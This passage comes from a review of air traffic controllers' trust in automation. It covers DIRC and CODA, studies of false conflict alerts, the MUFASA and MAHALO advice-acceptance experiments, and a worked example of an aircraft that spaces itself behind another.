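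DLR presents DIRC as a way to let one person run a sector that would normally have two. The second person also checks the first person's work, so DIRC would have to replace that check as well as share the work. If a 25 percent increase raised the sector's maximum from 40 flights an hour to 50, a controller who tried to review every flight would have 72 seconds for each instead of 90.

It would be more serious if DIRC failed at 50 flights an hour, because one controller would suddenly have more traffic than the sector allows for two. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should always be able to manage their area safely if their tools fail. The federation was one of DLR's partners in the project, but the announcements don't describe a test of whether controllers could do this with DIRC. A useful safety test would measure what happens in the minutes after DIRC fails or gives wrong advice at peak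 traffic.

### CODA, the European adaptive assistant

The European project CODA takes a more cautious approach. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant for en-route controllers that can take over only non-critical tasks. Preventing collisions and resolving conflicts remain the controller's job. The assistant has three modes:

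- **Manual:** it monitors and gives information.
- **Proactive-Light:** it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm.
- **Proactive-Strong:** it starts an action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

CODA chooses the mode from the traffic, the controller's tasks and an estimate of how ready the controller is to take on more. That estimate can use physiological measurements such as brain activity and heart signals. The software also predicts the next few minutes so it can offer help before a busy period begins. The display shows which tasks belong to the controller and which to CODA, to address the problem of each relying on the other to check.

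Proactive-Strong, the strongest mode, is the most vulnerable to controllers deferring. If the controller is too busy to respond, the action goes ahead in Proactive-Strong but not in Proactive-Light. If CODA switches to Proactive-Strong because the controller is overloaded, it relies on a veto when the controller has the least time to use one. Limiting the mode to non-critical tasks reduces the possible harm. The limit has to be strict, because even transferring an aircraft to the next frequency too early would prevent the first controller from giving it an urgent instruction.

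The team held workshops with expert controllers to decide which tasks CODA could take, when it could change modes and how much it should explain. Veyrié and colleagues present CODA as a design and do not claim that it increases capacity. In 2025, the project separately reported preliminary trials with controllers. CODA could plausibly limit deferring, but without figures for missed errors and unused vetoes, there is not yet evidence that it does.

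Procter and Rouncefield argue that AI tools can be useful without being perfectly dependable, because British controllers already work safely with imperfect tools whose weaknesses they know. DLR similarly found that trust depends on a system's performance, clear information about its limits, suitable training and gradual introduction. Both points are weaker for software in an aircraft, because controllers have less chance to get to know it.

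## When controllers doubt automation

A controller who doubts an automated system may ignore its alerts, override a manoeuvre that would have worked, keep asking the crew to confirm the manoeuvre, or leave extra space around the aircraft. If the automation was right, each of these responses reduces safety or efficiency.

Most alerts need no action, so ignoring one usually does no harm. Ignoring a true alert is dangerous because the aircraft keep getting closer while the controller attends to something else.

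A controller who overrides a sound automated manoeuvre replaces a workable plan with a hurried one. At worst, the crew gets contradictory commands from the controller and the automation, as happened before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen.

Repeated confirmation takes up radio time. A question and its answer last about 12 seconds, so asking three crews to confirm twice each in ten minutes takes about 72 seconds, or 12 percent of that time. Extra space between arrivals reduces the number of landings. At 150 knots, each added mile delays an aircraft by 24 seconds. If a controller adds a mile for 12 arrivals in an hour, the airport loses nearly five minutes, enough for four landings at the normal 3-mile spacing.

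### Conflict alerts that are often false

Most of the evidence on doubt concerns controllers' own tools, particularly the conflict alert. Psychologists have long suspected that frequent false alarms produce a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly to true alarms or ignore them. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in real traffic. The researchers examined radar tracks for 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities and noted whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft then changed its path, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

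The researchers classed 47 percent of the alerts as false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. Those facilities did not have more losses of separation either. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, so they were not relying on it to notice conflicts.

This is reassuring, but five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A simple correlation across five points must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers also can't tell from radar tracks whether a controller ignored an alert or looked at it and sensibly decided to wait.

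An earlier FAA study also used voice recordings. Agency managers requested it after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of en-route alerts and 44 percent of terminal alerts. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error or deviation, the FAA's terms for lapses such as a loss of separation. In 67 percent of the conflicts they did respond to, controllers had acted before the alert.

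Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they were valid under the software's rules but told the controller nothing useful. This is compatible with the lower figure of 47 percent for false alerts, because an alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance if the controller has just dealt with it. The estimate also depends on the method. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives figures of 62 percent en route and 44 percent near airports. These match the shares of alerts that received no response.

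### Why the laboratory result differs

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while watching for traffic conflicts on a cockpit display. As the display became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with its alerts less and their tracking improved, apparently because they had moved their attention from the alerts to the tracking task.

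Several differences could explain why Wickens and colleagues did not find this effect in control rooms. The students had to watch traffic while doing another task, but watching traffic is a controller's main job. Controllers can often judge an alert quickly because they have been following both aircraft for several minutes. FAA rules also require them to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert without delay, and a controller who ignores a true alert may have to explain it to investigators. No study has tested these explanations against one another, but they suggest that the effect would appear if controllers stopped following the traffic themselves.

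It might also appear at much higher false alarm rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a control system for upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, which is 99.4 percent, not the 99.9 percent given in the paper.

There was about one alert a day, and only two in 11 months were true, so most of the controllers may never have seen a true alert. Two is also too few to measure how well controllers respond to true alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that frequent false alerts might lead controllers to disregard alarms in general, especially if the conflict alert sounds the same as other alarms, such as the one for low altitude. But the controllers did not depend on the conflict alert, because they had other tools that helped them anticipate conflicts,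 including warnings when an aircraft left its route or cleared level.

A controller may miss an alert or respond weakly to it without doubting it. Before the 2025 Washington collision, the conflict alert began when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB's presentation. WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the board partly blamed misplaced priorities for the lack of safety alerts to the crews. Investigators also thought the controllers had probably become desensitised to near misses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. A controller used to aircraft passing close together may fully believe an alert but not think it urgent, and a more accurate alert would not fix that.

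### Rejecting one's own solution

Alerts only warn controllers of a problem. Other tools propose solutions, which controllers can doubt even if they agree that there is a conflict. *Solution space path planning* (2026) attributes the small number of such tools in daily use to controllers' limited acceptance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) suggests that acceptance is limited partly because software looking for the best route often produces manoeuvres that seem erratic or robotic to controllers. Neither paper supports its claim with measurements.

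The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept automation that solved conflicts the way they did. Sixteen controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later they saw disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that they believed came from automation. Some of the advice replayed their own earlier solutions. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that the controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match their style, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. They still rejected it 25 percent of the time.

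Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). They recruited 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each solved the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other exercises. Two weeks later, the software proposed either the participant's usual solution or a colleague's different but acceptable one.

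| Group | Own style accepted | Colleague's style accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trainees | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| 5 experienced controllers | not given | not given | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The trainees' preference for their own style rests on two pieces of advice and was not statistically significant. The experienced controllers accepted nearly all the advice, but two people said in the questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of trust, and the controllers may have accepted some advice out of deference.

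The experienced controllers also saw the same solutions labelled sometimes as a controller's advice and sometimes as automation's. They rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and noticeably closer to what they would have done. This suggests a mild prejudice against automation, but with only five controllers, the difference could easily be chance.

Controllers' inconsistency may be a better explanation for the rejections in MUFASA. Only three of the 14 participants always solved the test conflict by turning the same aircraft to the right. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, but this count ignores which aircraft they turned. A controller may therefore reject a replay without distrusting automation, because they would solve the conflict differently that day, so rejection rates may overstate distrust.

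### MAHALO: similarity and explanation

A later European project, MAHALO, tested matching advice and explanations together, using machine learning. Westin and colleagues ran the experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that proposed headings in 18 short runs, each with one conflict.

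The advice followed the controller's own pattern, the group's typical pattern, or a solution that the software had optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. The display also varied. The simplest version showed only a line for the new heading. A second added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and a third also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

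Controllers did not consistently prefer advice that matched their own style. In one of the two Italian scenarios, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with their own pattern. In one Swedish scenario, controllers clearly preferred their own or the group's pattern to the optimised advice. In the other, they rated both their own pattern and the optimised advice above the group's.

In Italy, the optimised advice came early and aimed to have the aircraft pass about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers generally responded better when this distance was close to the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the half of the group whose preferences were closer to the advice changed the distance by a median of zero, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles.

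Explanations had no significant effect overall, though acceptance tended to be slightly lower with more explanation. A plausible reason is that a controller who sees the exact distance the software is aiming for can also see that they would have chosen a different one. Westin and colleagues concluded that explanations should help controllers judge advice rather than persuade them to accept it.

The researchers also concluded that personalised advice is more acceptable and easier to work with, but their mixed results support only a weaker claim. The "personal" advice was a weak test of the idea because six examples of each conflict were too few to train a model for each controller, so the researchers had to construct the patterns by hand. The Italian controllers could modify advice but had no button to reject it. The paper reports statistical tests rather than acceptance percentages, so its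 results cannot be compared directly with MUFASA's 25 percent.

Controllers in the project also disliked basing decisions on the software's output without checking it first, according to the EU's CORDIS summary *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*. Checking the output is not disuse if the check is quick and the controller then acts on good advice.

### A self-spacing aircraft slows down

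An automated aircraft may already be acting when the controller first wonders what it is doing, whereas a tool on the controller's desk does nothing until the controller responds. Suppose Northline 421 is following another airliner towards a runway. The controller has told the crew to stay 84 seconds behind it, and software on board calculates the speed. Both aircraft are flying at 250 knots in still air, and a third, Redwing 7, is 6.5 nautical miles behind Northline at the same speed.

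Northline's software finds that the aircraft is only 74 seconds behind the leader. The aircraft slows from 250 to 225 knots, so the interval grows by 1 − 225/250, or a tenth of a second, every second. After 100 seconds the interval is correct and Northline returns to 250 knots.

The controller's screen shows Northline 5.1 miles behind the leader, well above the 3-mile minimum, so there seems to be no reason for it to slow down. But Redwing is now catching up at 25 knots. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, sums up a controller's reaction to such behaviour as "It's doing a strange thing, and I don't understand why".

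The controller could respond in several ways. The table gives distances for the final approach, after each aircraft has slowed to 140 knots at the same point.

| Controller's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave Northline alone | Northline is 3.3 miles behind the leader, and Redwing is about 3.3 miles behind Northline |
| Tell Northline to keep 250 knots | Northline is 2.9 miles behind the leader, below the minimum, unless someone corrects it |
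| Ask the crew why they are slowing | About 12 seconds of radio time, then the same result as leaving Northline alone |
| Slow Redwing by the same amount | Spacing is safe, but Redwing and every aircraft queued behind it lose 10 seconds |

The instruction to keep 250 knots looks harmless while Northline is still 5.1 miles behind the leader, but the problem appears several minutes later, when both aircraft are slower and the controller has less room to fix it. The controller might then have to take Northline off the approach, and could easily conclude that self-spacing doesn't work, even though the controller's own instruction, given out of distrust, would have caused the failure.

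Slowing Redwing is the cautious choice, but the delay it causes is easy to overlook. If five more aircraft are close behind, the six lose a minute in total. A controller who did this whenever a self-spacing aircraft changed speed would lose much of the capacity the procedure was meant to provide.

### When doubt is justified

The controller in this example would be right to ask one question, because the radar might show the same change of speed if Northline's crew had selected the wrong aircraft to follow. The reply "following Harbor 88, correcting to 84 seconds" would confirm both the leader and the interval. If the controller asks again a minute later with nothing new on the screen, that is disuse, because the question takes another 12 seconds and is unlikely to reveal anything.

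Doubt is justified when the controller has evidence that applies to the current situation, such as knowing that the system fails in these conditions or seeing something on another display that contradicts it. Procter and Rouncefield observed British controllers using such evidence to weed out spurious alerts. Doubt becomes disuse when the controller doubts every output because of a few bad experiences, or continues to resist after a check has shown that the system is right.

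The West African alerts show why a controller should distinguish between checking an alert and acting on it. It was reasonable to doubt these alerts, since only two of the 315 were true, but not to ignore them. Looking at each alert for five seconds would have taken a controller only 26 minutes over 11 months and covered both true ones. But a controller who turned an aircraft for every alert would have given 313 unnecessary instructions.

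### Explanations, advance notice and fewer alerts

In tests, explaining the software's advice has not reliably made controllers more likely to accept it. In the 2015 Swedish experiment, trainees thought a richer display made the software's reasoning much easier to understand, but they accepted no more of its advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested that the two displays they compared may have been too similar, since even the simpler one showed which headings were free. They also warned that a good explanation can hide an error, so an explanation that made controllers accept more advice might make them defer to the software.

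Matching advice to the controller has better support, mainly from MUFASA, but it would be hard to apply to aircraft. Northline passes through several controllers' airspace on one flight and can't adopt each one's habits. Personal styles could also confuse the next controller at a handover, who has to understand what the previous one was doing. It would be more practical for all self-spacing aircraft to behave in the same few ways, for example by making speed changes of a standard size, so controllers could learn what to expect.

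Controllers may also not want to use a system they don't yet trust, even though they may need to use it before they can trust it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn proposed, but did not test, having software start by imitating the controller and gradually introduce better solutions as trust grows.

Advance notice of intent would address the self-spacing example more directly. Before slowing, Northline's software could send the controller's screen a short line such as "225 knots for 100 seconds, correcting interval". The controller would then know that Redwing was gaining on Northline only temporarily and could calculate that it would end up 5.8 miles behind. This is only a proposal, and the experiments described here tested explanations of advice, not advance notice. The messages could also become a nuisance if a dozen aircraft announced every small correction, so the software might announce only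 speed changes above a set size, perhaps 15 knots.

The FAA team's main recommendation in 2007 was to reduce nuisance alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggested a snooze function that would silence an alert but bring it back if the situation met further criteria. They also suggested making alerts more conspicuous as a conflict becomes more urgent. The NTSB made a similar recommendation about the conflict alert after the Washington collision.

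Better prediction software has greatly reduced false alerts in replays of recorded traffic, so this part of the remedy is technically feasible. But replays can't show whether controllers would respond better to the alerts that remain. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers did not respond better at facilities with fewer false alerts, so the main benefit may be fewer interruptions.
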